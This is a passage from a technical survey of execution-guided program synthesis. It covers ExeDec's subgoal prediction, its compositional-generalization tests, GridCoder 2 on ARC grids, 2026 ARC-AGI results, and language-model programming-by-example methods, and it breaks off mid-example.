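Every expression in a string program reads the original input, so after each step ExeDec keeps the input the same and removes the finished part from the target output. In a list program, ExeDec adds each new value to the inputs and keeps the target the same, because the last line has to produce the whole target.

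The next table shows ExeDec solving a list task whose inputs are a list x0 and a number x1. `Scanl1 (+)` computes running totals, and `Take x1 x2` keeps the first x1 elements of x2.

| Line | New value | Target |
|---|---|---|
| inputs | x0 = [5, -2, 1], x1 = 2 | [3, 5] |
| `x2 = Scanl1 (+) x0` | [5, 3, 4] | [3, 5] |
| `x3 = Take x1 x2` | [5, 3] | [3, 5] |
| `x4 = Sort x3` | [3, 5] | [3, 5] |

At each of the three steps, the subgoals matched the new values on every example.

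Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt (2025) point out in *Shedding Light on Task Decomposition in Program Synthesis* that the two languages pose different difficulties. The expressions in a string program hardly depend on one another, so it is easier to learn how to divide a task. But a string program has little chance to correct a mistake, because wrong text ends the attempt, as in DP-Beam. List programs can recover from a poor line, but there are many more ways to divide a list task into steps.

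### Training the two models

Both models are Transformers with three layers and four attention heads. Shi and colleagues trained them on random programs that they ran and split into steps, much as Chen, Liu and Song did for Karel. The program that squares and then sorts a list gives two training samples.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values so far | x0 = [5, 3, -4] | x0 = [5, 3, -4], x1 = [25, 9, 16] |
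| Target | [9, 16, 25] | [9, 16, 25] |
| Next value | [25, 9, 16] | [9, 16, 25] |
| Next line | `Map (**2) x0` | `Sort x1` |

The subgoal model learns to predict the next value from the values so far and the target. The synthesizer learns to predict the next line of code from the values so far and the next value. It receives the target only at the last step, where the target is the next value.

Each model trained on 500,000 batches of 128 samples, or 64 million program steps. Training took about a day for strings and five hours for lists on eight Google TPU v2 chips.

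Programs longer than those in training need more variables. If the training programs always used names in order and ended at `x5`, the synthesizer would never learn to use `x6`. The list programs used in training therefore have random variable names. The synthesizer writes only the right-hand side of each line, such as `Sort x1`, and ExeDec assigns the result to the next free name.

All values in these samples come from the reference program, so ExeDec has the weakness of imitation learning described earlier. In training, every subgoal was also the result of a real line of code, but at test time the synthesizer may receive a subgoal that no single operation can reach.

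The subgoal model also needs a change to its attention layers, which use relative positions, meaning the distance between two tokens rather than their places in the sequence. The model writes its subgoals one after another, so the distance between a subgoal and its example varies. Suppose three encoded examples start at positions 0, 20 and 45, and each subgoal is five tokens long. The subgoals start at positions 0, 5 and 10, which are 0, 15 and 35 places away from the starts of their examples. Aligned relative attention resets the position count at the start of each subgoal to the position where its example starts, so the distance between the two starts is always zero.

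### The same system without subgoals

To test whether subgoals help, Shi and colleagues built a version of ExeDec without them, the no-subgoal ablation. A single model predicts the next line directly from the values so far and the target. In the training table, it learns to go from the first two rows to the last. The interpreter still runs each line, and the update rules are the same, so this version works much like PCCoder with a newer network.

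A trace from the string tests shows how the subgoals can help. The task turns "alan Turing1" into "1.TURING, Alan" and "8:grace, HoppeR&" into "8.HOPPER, Grace". Both systems wrote the number and the full stop correctly. They then needed `Compose` to put the surname in capitals, but in training `Compose` had appeared only in single-expression programs, where its result was the whole output.

The version without subgoals still had to produce "TURING, Alan" and "HOPPER, Grace". It tried to capitalize everything after the comma, which gave "HOPPER&" for the second name and ended the attempt. ExeDec's subgoal model predicted "TURING" and "HOPPER". The synthesizer again had a task in which `Compose` had to produce the entire output, as in training, and correctly capitalized the last word.

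In the list task above, the version without subgoals also started correctly, with the running totals [5, 3, 4]. It needed only `Take` and `Sort` to finish, but it added five more lines, the last of which recomputed the running totals. It then wrote `Drop x2 x7`, which failed because `Drop` needs a number and x2 is a list.

These traces use a beam of one, and Shi and colleagues chose them to illustrate ExeDec's strengths, so they don't show how often such failures happen. ExeDec also uses two models in this comparison, each the same size as the ablation's single model. A smaller ExeDec, with about as many parameters in total as the ablation, did only slightly worse than the full one, so the extra parameters don't explain most of the difference between ExeDec and the ablation.

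### One beam search across both models

The algorithm above describes a single attempt. In practice, ExeDec runs many attempts together in one beam search, where each candidate C is a sequence of subgoals and subprograms. Its score after t steps is

Score(C) = Σⱼ [log p(Sⱼ | Iⱼ, Oⱼ) + log p(Pⱼ | Iⱼ, Sⱼ) + Valid(Cⱼ)]

The sum runs over the steps j = 1 to t. At step j, Sⱼ contains the subgoals for all the examples, Pⱼ is the subprogram, and Cⱼ is the candidate up to that step. The first term is the subgoal model's log-probability and the second is the synthesizer's. Valid is 0 for an acceptable candidate and −∞ for any other, which removes unacceptable candidates.

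In ExeDec, each model call extends the candidates already in the beam and adds to their scores, instead of starting a separate search from a single empty candidate with a score of 0. Each candidate's score therefore combines the two models' probabilities. The table shows three candidates for the first step of the list task, with invented probabilities.

| Subgoal | Probability | Line | Probability | Product |
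|---|---|---|---|---|
| [9, 16, 25] | 0.5 | `Sort x0` | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| [25, 9, 16] | 0.4 | `Map (**2) x0` | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| [25, 9, 15] | 0.05 | `Map (**2) x0` | 0.8 | 0.04 |

The most probable subgoal is the final target, but no single operation reaches it. If the synthesizer spreads its probability over many operations in such a case, each one gets a low probability, which lowers the subgoal's score, and [25, 9, 16] then ranks first. This works only if the beam is wide enough to keep [25, 9, 16] until the synthesizer's probabilities are included.

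The third candidate has a slightly wrong subgoal but leads to the same line as the second. Keeping both would waste a place in the beam, so ExeDec gives the lower-scoring one a validity of −∞. It does the same when different subprograms combine into programs with the same behavior.

ExeDec also removes candidates if they contain a subgoal or subprogram it can't parse, if their code fails to run, or if they reach a limit such as the maximum number of steps. Further checks depend on the language.

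ExeDec's search can explore different solutions by trying different subgoals. On list tasks like those in training, widening the beam from one to ten raised ExeDec's success rate from 39.1% to 61.2%. The same change added only about three percentage points for a Transformer that writes the whole program at once.

### Where the errors arise

Shi and colleagues also measured each model's accuracy on single steps. They started each test from a state that the reference program passes through and had the model make one prediction. A predicted subgoal counted as correct only if it matched the reference values on every example, while a predicted line of code had to behave like the reference line. The synthesizer received the reference subgoals, so the subgoal model's mistakes did not affect its score. These are the results for the list language.

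| Test tasks | Subgoal model | Synthesizer with correct subgoals | Without subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 55.8% | 98.9% | 64.4% |
| Longer programs | 31.6% | 96.4% | 41.9% |
| New mixtures of operations | 38.0% | 94.3% | 40.0% |
| Groups of operations in a new order | 16.4% | 77.8% | 17.9% |
| `Scanl1` inside longer programs | 40.8% | 91.3% | 44.4% |
| `Scanl1` with new functions | 40.3% | 60.0% | 41.5% |

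On tasks like those in training, the synthesizer almost always finds the right line when given the value the line should produce. The hard part is predicting that value. The last row is a partial exception, because its tests also required lines unlike any in training. `Scanl1` appeared in training only with subtraction and minimum, but the tests required it with addition, multiplication or maximum.

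String tasks don't have this imbalance. On tasks like those in training, the subgoal model scores 97.7% and the synthesizer 97.1%, and the subgoal model stays above 90% in all the other tests. The next piece of a string is visible in the remaining output, so the subgoal model only has to predict where that piece ends. In a list task, the next value may not appear anywhere, so the model has to compute it.

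The first row's figures for predicting subgoals (55.8%) and predicting code directly (64.4%) measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that predicting subgoals is worse. With three examples and lists of up to five elements, a subgoal can contain 15 numbers, and one wrong digit makes it count as an error. Code such as `Map (**2) x0` is short, and the interpreter does the arithmetic.

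The reference is also only one of many possible solutions. If a subgoal matched with a probability of 55.8% at every step, independently of the others, the subgoals for a three-step program would all match only about 17% of the time:

0.558³ ≈ 0.17

ExeDec's success rate of 61.2% on programs of one to four lines suggests that it often succeeds with subgoals that differ from the reference.

### Solutions that differ from the reference

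A different subgoal may belong to another valid route, or it may be a slightly wrong version of a useful value. Shi and colleagues emphasize the second case. They often saw the synthesizer write the right line from a slightly incorrect subgoal, because it can write only one operation and chooses one whose result is close to the subgoal.

Zenkner and colleagues traced a run in which both things happened. The reference program computes the running maximum in one line, replacing each element with the largest number up to that point. ExeDec used two lines.

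| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x0 | [42, -48] | [-35, -21] | [39, 32] |
| Target | [42, 42] | [-35, -21] | [39, 39] |
| First subgoal | [-48, 42] | [-35, -21] | [32, 29] |
| `x1 = Sort x0` | [-48, 42] | [-35, -21] | [32, 39] |
| Second subgoal | [48, 42] | [-35, -21] | [39, 39] |
| `x2 = ZipWith (max) x0 x1` | [42, 42] | [-35, -21] | [39, 39] |

The subgoal model predicted 29 instead of 39 and 48 instead of 42. Each time, the synthesizer still found a suitable operation from the other numbers, and the interpreter computed the right values. The last line takes the larger of the two numbers at each position of x0 and x1.

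This program counts as a solution because it fits the three examples, but it doesn't compute the running maximum in general. It does so for every two-element list, and all three examples use two-element lists. For [3, 1, 2], the running maximum is [3, 3, 3], while ExeDec's program sorts the list to [1, 2, 3] and returns [3, 2, 3].

To see how common such detours are, Zenkner and colleagues compared more than 8,900 of ExeDec's list solutions and 26,000 of its string solutions with the reference programs. The subgoals usually matched on strings, even when the code differed, but on lists both differed in most solutions. If the synthesizer had mainly been correcting small errors, the code should have matched more often, so most list solutions seem to follow another route. The comparison can't rule out that the synthesizer also corrects many errors along these routes, because a program that leaves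 the reference path early may not match it later even if every correction succeeds.

ExeDec's list solutions also tend to have more steps than the reference. In another run, it used six lines to turn [-2, -25, 1] into [-2, -2, 1], which again takes only one line with the running maximum. It sorted the list, used four lines for calculations that ended with the original list, and then took the larger of the two lists' numbers at each position, as before. From the second line on, the synthesizer's code produced every subgoal exactly, but four of the subgoals were useless.

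Zenkner and colleagues therefore asked whether the subgoals are needed. They removed the subgoal model and gave the same trained synthesizer the final target in place of the next subgoal. They ran this system, REGISM, on the list tasks for as many steps as ExeDec had used. Unlike the model in the no-subgoal ablation, the synthesizer had never learned to divide a task into steps.

REGISM did much worse than ExeDec on tasks that required longer programs than those in training, but only slightly worse on the other tasks combined. Its solutions had about as many steps as the reference programs. A large part of ExeDec's success on lists therefore seems to come from running one line at a time and trying again from the result, even without a useful subgoal. But Zenkner and colleagues couldn't explain why ExeDec solves some tasks that REGISM doesn't, since ExeDec's subgoals were no closer to the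 reference on those tasks.

### What the design requires

Training ExeDec requires programs already divided into steps, with the values after each step. Random programs in a small language provide this automatically, because every line or expression is a step. Shi and colleagues note that collecting such data in a general-purpose language takes more work, especially if the steps should be natural. They suspect that more natural steps might also give better results.

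Each new language also needs a hand-written update rule. The rules for strings and lists are simple, partly because neither language has explicit loops or branches. A loop body produces a new state on every iteration, so a language with loops would need a rule for which of these states the model should predict.

The subgoal model writes every value out in full. This is manageable for lists of up to five numbers, but a table with thousands of rows would need thousands of correct tokens before the synthesizer could start. For more complex objects, Shi and colleagues suggest predicting an abstraction of the value instead. In the list task, the subgoal might be "the squares of the input" or "a list of positive numbers". Such descriptions would be shorter and avoid arithmetic errors, but more operations would satisfy a vaguer one.

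The steps are also small. A programmer may think of "remove the duplicates" as one step even if it takes several lines, but ExeDec has to predict a state after each line. Shi and colleagues include pseudocode for a hierarchical version that could divide a task at more than one level, but leave building and testing it to future work.

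## Tests on longer programs and new combinations

A synthesizer that can compute running totals and can sort a list should also be able to do one after the other, even if no training program combined them. Compositional generalization is the ability to solve tasks that need longer programs than those in the training data, or new combinations of operations. Earlier tests of execution-guided systems, such as PCCoder's on 14-statement tasks and Ellis and colleagues' on long drawing programs, mainly varied program length. Shi and colleagues designed five tests to go with ExeDec and trained new models for each.

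### Five kinds of new program

Two of the tests divide the operations into groups, which Shi and colleagues call concepts. In the list language, one group contains `Map` and the operations that don't take a function as an argument, such as `Take` and `Sort`. The other contains `Filter`, `Count`, `ZipWith` and `Scanl1`.

| Test | Training programs, for example | Test programs, for example |
|---|---|---|
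| Longer programs | one to four lines | five lines |
| Mixed concepts | `Take`, then `Sort`; or `Filter`, then `Scanl1` | `Scanl1`, then `Sort` |
| Reversed order | `Sort`, then `Scanl1` | `Scanl1`, then `Sort` |
| New operation inside a composition | `Scanl1` alone; or `Take`, then `Sort` | `Scanl1`, then `Sort` |
| New functionality | `Scanl1 (min)`, a running minimum | `Scanl1 (max)`, a running maximum |

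The same two operations can appear in three of the tests, because whether a combination is new depends on the training data. In the mixed-concepts test, no training program uses operations from both groups. In the reversed-order test, training programs use both groups, but always with the `Sort` group first. In the test of a new operation, a quarter of the training programs consist of a single `Scanl1` line and the rest don't use it.

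The string tests follow the same plan. Training programs have up to six expressions, and the length test requires seven to ten. One group of operations extracts part of the input, while the other changes the whole input or adds a constant character. The new operation is `Compose`. In the test of new functionality, the training programs use `Compose`, but never with an extraction inside it, so an expression that extracts the first word and then capitalizes it appears only in the test.

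Programmers face similar problems in ordinary code. They may need to combine two libraries they have only used separately in one function, or want to check a function's results with a test they usually run on its inputs.

### Tasks with more than one solution

Dividing random programs into training and test sets isn't enough, because a task can have several solutions. For example, a random program that squares a list with `ZipWith (*) x0 x0` and then sorts it uses both groups of operations, so it seems to belong in the mixed-concepts test. But `Map (**2) x0` also squares a list, and `Map` and `Sort` are in the same group. A model could solve the task with the kind of program it was trained on, so its success wouldn't show that it can mix concepts.

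For lists, Shi and colleagues therefore enumerated all programs of both kinds up to a maximum length and found every shortest solution to each task. They allowed a task in the test set only if all its shortest solutions were of the test kind, and in the training set if at least one was of the training kind. The square-and-sort task has two-line solutions of both kinds, so they could use it only for training.

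This check misses longer alternatives. A task whose shortest solution is `Scanl1 (max) x0` counts as a test of new functionality. But the longer ExeDec program described earlier, which sorts the list and then takes the larger number at each position, can solve some of these tasks without `Scanl1`. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say such cases are extremely difficult to detect in general.

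They didn't apply the check to strings, where they expected fewer alternative solutions, but one of their own traces contains an alternative. The task turns "12.04 1999" into "1999/12/04" and belongs to the test of `Compose` in longer programs. After writing the year and a slash, ExeDec finished with one new combination:

```
Compose(Replace('.', '/'), GetFirst(CHAR, 5))
```

This takes the first five characters and replaces the full stop with a slash. The version of ExeDec without subgoals instead wrote the month, another slash and the day as three expressions, without `Compose`. Both programs count as successes, so the string scores can overstate how often a system used the new combination.

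### ExeDec's results

Each system attempted 1,000 tasks per test with a beam of ten. A program had to fit all the given examples to count as a solution. The table gives averages over five training runs. The plain Transformer writes the whole program at once, as RobustFill does. The "no shift" columns show results on tasks like those in training.

| System | Strings, no shift | Strings, five tests | Lists, no shift | Lists, five tests |
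|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExeDec | 95.5% | 87.0% | 61.2% | 23.1% |
| Without subgoals | 94.9% | 80.2% | 64.7% | 18.1% |
| Plain Transformer | 90.9% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 5.7% |

The three systems perform fairly similarly on familiar tasks, but in the five tests, ExeDec solves 2.1 times as many string tasks and 4.1 times as many list tasks as the plain Transformer.

Most of this gain comes from building the program step by step. On strings, the version without subgoals scores 37.8 percentage points more than the plain Transformer in the five tests, and subgoals add another 6.8. On lists, the two gains are 12.4 and 5.0 points. Subgoals still cut the share of unsolved string tasks by about a third, from 19.8% to 13.0%.

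With a beam of one, the plain Transformer became the best of the three on familiar tasks, at 83.7% on strings and 50.7% on lists. But ExeDec still led in the five tests, at 73.1% on strings and 8.4% on lists, compared with 33.9% and 4.9% for the plain Transformer.

Planning alone doesn't explain ExeDec's lead. Shi and colleagues also tested Latent Programmer, an earlier system that plans each program as a sequence of learned symbols before writing it. With a beam of ten, it solved 33.7% of the string tasks and 3.5% of the list tasks in the five tests. Its plan doesn't consist of values that an interpreter can check. But Latent Programmer also used smaller networks, because its training program ran out of memory, so the comparison isn't even.

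List tasks remained hard for every system. ExeDec failed on more than three quarters of them in the five tests, although the programs had at most five lines. But its search, with a beam of ten, was small compared with PCCoder's, and a wider beam might solve many of the tasks it missed.

### Misleading patterns in the training programs

Subgoals helped most with mixed concepts and with new operations inside a composition, but on longer list programs, the version without subgoals did slightly better than ExeDec. Shi and colleagues attribute this to "spurious patterns", regularities that hold throughout the training programs but not in the test programs.

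Some of these patterns concern a step's position in the program. If no training program has more than four lines, a model can learn that the fourth line always produces the target, which is wrong for a five-line program. In the reversed-order test, a model can learn that the first half of a program always uses the `Sort` group. The plain Transformer is especially prone to learning such patterns because it has direct access to all the code it has written. The step-by-step systems instead receive the current values, which indicate the position only indirectly, for example through the number of stored variables. The version without subgoals has the same advantage as ExeDec, so subgoals add little here.

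Other patterns connect a step to the rest of the program. In the mixed-concepts test, every training program stays within one group, so the rest of the program shows which group to use next. A model that chooses the next line without subgoals receives the final target and can learn to infer from it what the other lines will do. ExeDec's synthesizer receives only the next subgoal, so if the subgoal is correct, the synthesizer has a one-line task like those in its training data.

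The list task from the previous section that needs running totals, `Take` and `Sort` illustrates the difference. After the running totals, the version without subgoals wrote five unnecessary lines that used only `Scanl1`, `Filter` and `ZipWith`, all from the same group. The plain Transformer also continued with operations from that group.

Shi and colleagues then gave the systems the same task with the running totals in place of the original input, so the program still needed only `Take` and `Sort`. All three solved it. The version without subgoals could therefore use those two operations, but apparently not when the stored values showed that the program had started with `Scanl1`. This is persuasive evidence for one task, but they don't report how often the same change would help on others.

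In the test of new functionality, the unfamiliar part is within a single step. A perfect subgoal doesn't help much if the synthesizer has never used `Scanl1` with `max`. As a result, both step-by-step systems gained less over the plain Transformer in the string version of this test than in the other tests.

Single-step accuracy on strings gives a rough check of the whole explanation. Multiplying the subgoal model's accuracy by the synthesizer's estimates the accuracy of one ExeDec step. Compared with the accuracy of the version without subgoals, this estimate is about four points higher for mixed concepts and new operations, about equal for longer programs, and three points lower for new functionality. The gain is about two points on the reversed-order test, where the explanation implies little benefit. The estimate is slightly too low for ExeDec because the synthesizer can sometimes write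 the right expression from a wrong subgoal.

REGISM gives ExeDec's synthesizer the final target instead of subgoals. Zenkner and colleagues found that it did worse than ExeDec on mixed concepts but as well or better in some other list tests. REGISM was also weak on longer programs, unlike the version trained without subgoals. This suggests that longer tasks require a model trained to divide up the work, but that the model doesn't have to write down the intermediate values.

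### Ouellette's test with colored grids

Strings and short lists are narrow domains. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, Ouellette (2025) ran a similar test on colored grids from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, with up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colors, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

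Ouellette's system, GridCoder 2, uses a small Transformer and a language in which every instruction does one simple thing. The example program recolors every cell that isn't black (color 0). The last column shows the results for a row of three cells with the colors 0, 5 and 3.

| Instruction | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `equal` | tests whether each cell is black | yes, no, no |
| `switch` | turns each yes into color 0 and each no into color 2 | 0, 2, 2 |
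| `del` | removes the list of yes and no from memory | |
| `set_pixels` | writes the new colors into the grid | 0, 2, 2 |

The interpreter runs each instruction, and the network receives the result along with the earlier values and the target. PCCoder uses a separate output to choose which values to drop, but in GridCoder 2 deletion is part of the program. Memory holds five values, and when it is full the search allows only `del`.

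From each state, the network proposes every instruction it gives a probability above 1%. The search puts the resulting partial programs into one queue and always continues with the most probable one, so it can return to an earlier choice. If it runs out of candidates early, it starts again and raises the probability of some randomly chosen tokens.

Ouellette trained GridCoder 2 on examples of 14 tasks that flip a grid, shift it by one cell, color its cells green, or combine two of these operations. Ouellette then tested it on seven new tasks, with ten versions of each. GridCoder 2 had three minutes per version, about the average time the ARC competition allows.

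The new tasks resemble several of Shi and colleagues' tests. One training task shifts the grid right and then flips it horizontally, and a new task applies the same operations in the opposite order. Two new tasks combine three operations, while the training tasks combine at most two. Another new task shifts the grid left, while the training tasks shift it only right, up and down.

| New task | Network without search | Search without execution feedback | Search with execution feedback | Test-time fine-tuning from scratch |
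|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift right, color green | 10% | 70% | 100% | 10% |
| Flip horizontally, shift right | 0% | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Shift diagonally | 10% | 70% | 100% | 40% |
| Rotate by 180 degrees | 40% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Flip horizontally, shift right, flip vertically | 0% | 10% | 70% | 0% |
| Color green, shift diagonally | 0% | 0% | 60% | 10% |
| Shift left | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| All seven, median of five runs | 10% | 42.86% | 80% | 10% |

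The first and third columns of results are the easiest to compare, because both use the same network and give it the same intermediate values. The system solves 10% of the tasks when it follows only the most probable instruction at each step, and 80% when it searches. Access to the intermediate values therefore helps little on new combinations unless the system can also try alternatives.

The second column shows results for GridCoder, Ouellette's earlier system. On the four tasks that combine two operations, GridCoder averages 72.5% and GridCoder 2 averages 95%. On the other three, GridCoder averages 3% and GridCoder 2 averages 60%. Execution feedback might well matter more as programs get longer, but GridCoder also uses a different language, with larger and more specialized operations. The difference between their overall averages, 42.86% and 80%, may come from the language, the feedback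 or both.

Ouellette also tested an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly revises a program to raise its score. The score was the share of matching cells, and the model was GPT-4.1 mini, with no extra training on grids. It solved every version of the left shift and nothing else. On the first task in the table, it soon found the right color but never discovered the shift. The result is weak evidence about current models, which are much stronger, and three minutes allows few revisions.

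### What the fine-tuning scores measure

In test-time fine-tuning, a model trains on many puzzles, then briefly on the example pairs of the puzzle it has to solve. It then predicts the output grid directly, without producing a program. Ouellette used Omni-ARC, which had come second in the 2024 ARC competition, and took the most common of eight predictions per puzzle as the answer.

For the main comparison, Ouellette trained Omni-ARC's language model from scratch on the 14 tasks, without the weights it had learned from other data. With those weights and all the usual training methods, Omni-ARC solved 90% of the new tasks, more than GridCoder 2.

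| Version of Omni-ARC | New tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original weights, transformed training grids, test-time fine-tuning | 90% |
| The same, without test-time fine-tuning | 50% |
| From scratch, with transformed training grids and fine-tuning | 35.7% |
| From scratch, with fine-tuning but without those transformations | 10% |

The 90% doesn't measure how well the system composes operations it learned from the 14 tasks, for two reasons. The language model had already trained on large amounts of other data, which may include shifting and flipping tables of numbers. Omni-ARC also makes extra training puzzles by flipping and rotating grids, which can reproduce the test tasks. Flipping both grids in a "shift right" example horizontally turns it into "shift left". Another training task shifts a grid up and then flips it vertically. Rotating both grids turns this into the new task of flipping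 horizontally and then shifting right.

For the model trained from scratch, these transformations raised the success rate from 0% to 90% on the left shift and from 10% to 70% on the flip followed by a right shift. They didn't help with the 180-degree rotation or with the first of the two tasks that combine three operations.

Ouellette concludes that test-time fine-tuning mostly brings out knowledge that a model already has. The rise from 50% to 90% fits this view, but it could also mean that a pretrained model combines familiar operations better after fine-tuning. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the pretraining data contained. The distinction doesn't matter to a user who only wants the puzzles solved, since 90% is better than 80% either way.

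The 10% result for training from scratch also has limits. Ouellette argues that the comparison, if anything, favors fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model trained on 800,000 pairs of grids and GridCoder 2 on 200,000. But GridCoder 2 also has a hand-made language that supplies coordinates, colors and an exact way to write cells, while the fine-tuned model has to learn from examples alone how to move a cell without changing its color. The experiment therefore compares two complete approaches, including the knowledge a programmer built into GridCoder 2.

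### From seven tasks to real puzzles

GridCoder 2's score varied little over five runs, from 78.4% to 82.8%. The choice of tasks creates more uncertainty. There are only seven, and all consist of flips, one-cell shifts and a single change of color, so a different set could produce a different ranking.

Ouellette also tried real puzzles from the training set of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original. Ouellette first added 11 operations to the language and six tasks to the training data, after which the language could express solutions to at most 18 of the puzzles. GridCoder 2 solved 15 of these, or 1.5% of the whole ARC-AGI-2 training set, and the network without search solved five. The main obstacle was the language, which had no way to detect objects in a grid and move them as a whole.

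GridCoder 2 sometimes found programs shorter than its training programs. The training programs for a right shift also clear the leftmost column, and GridCoder 2 left this step out when the column was already empty. Ouellette presents the shorter program as an efficient solution, but it would leave old colors behind on a grid where that column isn't empty. Other shortcuts work on every grid, such as flipping a grid horizontally with one instruction instead of three.

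### ARC-AGI at the end of 2026

No AI system had scored above 29% on ARC-AGI-2 when Ouellette wrote, and Ouellette took this as evidence that AI lacked something fundamental. The best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24.03% on the private test set, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), but systems have since solved most of the benchmark. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in 2026 and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. Among commercial models, ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 94.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

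Some of the strongest entries write programs and run them. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system where several copies of a language model independently write and test programs that transform the grids. Another stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, running offline on four graphics processors. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so we can't tell from the score how much running the programs contributed.

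Most of these systems start from pretrained language models, so their scores can't be used to answer Ouellette's narrower question about learning to combine a known set of operations. But some are trained from scratch, including a model with 76 million parameters that Faisal mentions, which scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

A search without any neural network can also solve some of the puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, which uses an evolutionary search to find short programs that reproduce the grids. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. NVARC's winning score of 24.03% came from the private test set, so the difference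 between the two scores doesn't measure exactly how much the symbolic search added.

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces grid pairs with interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Scores depend heavily on what a model can carry over from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the standard setup, in which a model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in this setup and 100% with software that also preserved its reasoning state between moves. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard setup, at 81.2%.

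## Language models as proposers of operations

The systems described so far choose from a fixed list of operations, such as the 1,298 possible next lines in PCCoder. A language model trained on public code can write any line of Python. It can also supply facts that the examples leave out. In *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, Li and Ellis (2024) describe a task where the program must turn "NY" into "New York" and "CA" into "California". A string language like FlashFill's can't produce the name of a state that is missing from the examples, but their model wrote a program containing a table of state names.

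This broad knowledge makes test results harder to interpret. ExeDec chose every training program, so it was clear which combinations of operations were new. Few people can check a pretrained model's training data, where a combination that looks new may be common.

Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench*, which tests models in languages that have very little public code. The best model they tested solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of five deliberately strange languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. In the two-dimensional language Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 solved 2.5% of the problems from the documentation alone, 8.8% after three worked examples, and 11.2% with up to five rounds of feedback from an interpreter. These languages are awkward by design, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the drop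 from 100%. But the experiment shows that running the code helps little when a model can barely write the language.

### Fine-tuned models that write Python

Li and Ellis found that pretrained models were poor at writing programs from examples alone, so they fine-tuned two DeepSeekCoder models, with 7 billion and 33 billion parameters. Because public code rarely comes with suitable input-output pairs, they started from a small set of tasks, such as 50 list problems, and prompted a language model to write similar programs and inputs. They ran these programs in a Python interpreter to get the outputs. They then trained the models to predict each program from its examples, the same objective as RobustFill's.

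On a new task, the model writes many programs, and the system returns one at random from those that fit the examples. On text-editing tasks from Microsoft's PROSE collection, the larger model's generalization accuracy was 82%, compared with 33% for Flash Fill in Excel. In 88% of tasks, at least one of the model's programs was correct on the held-out examples. The gap between 82% and 88% comes from tasks where the model wrote a correct program but the system returned a different one that also fit the visible examples.

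The model almost never succeeded on its first attempt and had to generate tens or hundreds of programs per task, which took a few minutes on one graphics card. Long programs weren't consistently harder to find than short ones. The best predictor of the number of attempts was the probability the model assigned to the solution given the examples, so it was doing more than guessing common programs.

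Accuracy fell when the test tasks differed from the fine-tuning data. The smaller model scored 76% on PROSE tasks when its training data was generated from other PROSE tasks, and 59% when it was generated from easier string tasks. To reduce this gap, Li and Ellis ran the model on unsolved tasks of the target kind, added the solutions it found to the starting set, generated new training data and fine-tuned again. This raised the number of text and list tasks solved by about 16%, and roughly tripled the number of long drawing programs found by a model that had been trained on short ones. However, the model still failed on tasks unlike any it could already solve.

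### Subgoals in a prompt

ExeDec's method also works without training a model. Shi and colleagues gave Google's PaLM 2 a description of the string or list language, four solved tasks and a new task, and compared three kinds of prompt. In the simplest, the model writes the whole program at once. In the step-by-step version, the model writes one line, an interpreter runs it, and the next prompt includes the results. In the ExeDec version, the model predicts the next line's results before writing the line. The interpreter then runs the line, and its results replace the predictions in the next prompt.

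Both step-by-step prompts therefore contain the same information about earlier steps and differ only in whether the values come before or after the code. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 200 with five samples per task. "Shifted" is the average over the five tests of new combinations and longer programs described in the previous section, with programs of at most three steps.

| Prompt | Strings, ordinary | Strings, shifted | Lists, ordinary | Lists, shifted | Lists in Python, ordinary | Lists in Python, shifted |
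|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program | 15 | 1.8 | 36 | 6.0 | 34 | 6.2 |
| Step by step | 29 | 3.8 | 51 | 10.4 | 42 | 10.4 |
| ExeDec | 32 | 4.0 | 56 | 9.8 | 59 | 16.2 |

In the string and list columns, programs call an invented library named `dsl`, so that the model can't have seen its functions. In the last two columns, the list programs use ordinary Python, such as `sorted(x1)`, for everything except `Scanl1`. Predicting values first helps most in those two columns.

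Those two columns are also the weakest test of generalization. A program that squares a list and sorts it may differ from the four solved tasks in the prompt, but similar Python is probably common in the pretraining data. With the invented library, predicting values first made almost no difference on the shifted tasks.

The absolute scores are low, since 16.2 out of 200 is 8%. With one attempt per task, 95% of the failed Python programs ran without an error but gave wrong outputs. PaLM 2 is an old model, so the differences between prompts are more informative than the scores.

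### Searching inside one prompt

The step-by-step prompts above follow a single path. Verbruggen, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Execution-Guided Within-Prompt Search for Programming-by-Example*, instead put several alternatives into one growing program. One of their tasks has the inputs a = "1 2 3" and b = "2 3" and the output "13". Suppose the program already contains `v1 = a[0]` and `v2 = a.split()`. The next round goes as follows:

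1. The model, GPT-4o, proposes four versions of the next line: `b.split()[-1]`, `b.split()`, `b[4]` and `b.split()[0]`.
2. The interpreter runs them. `b[4]` fails because b has only three characters, so the search drops it.
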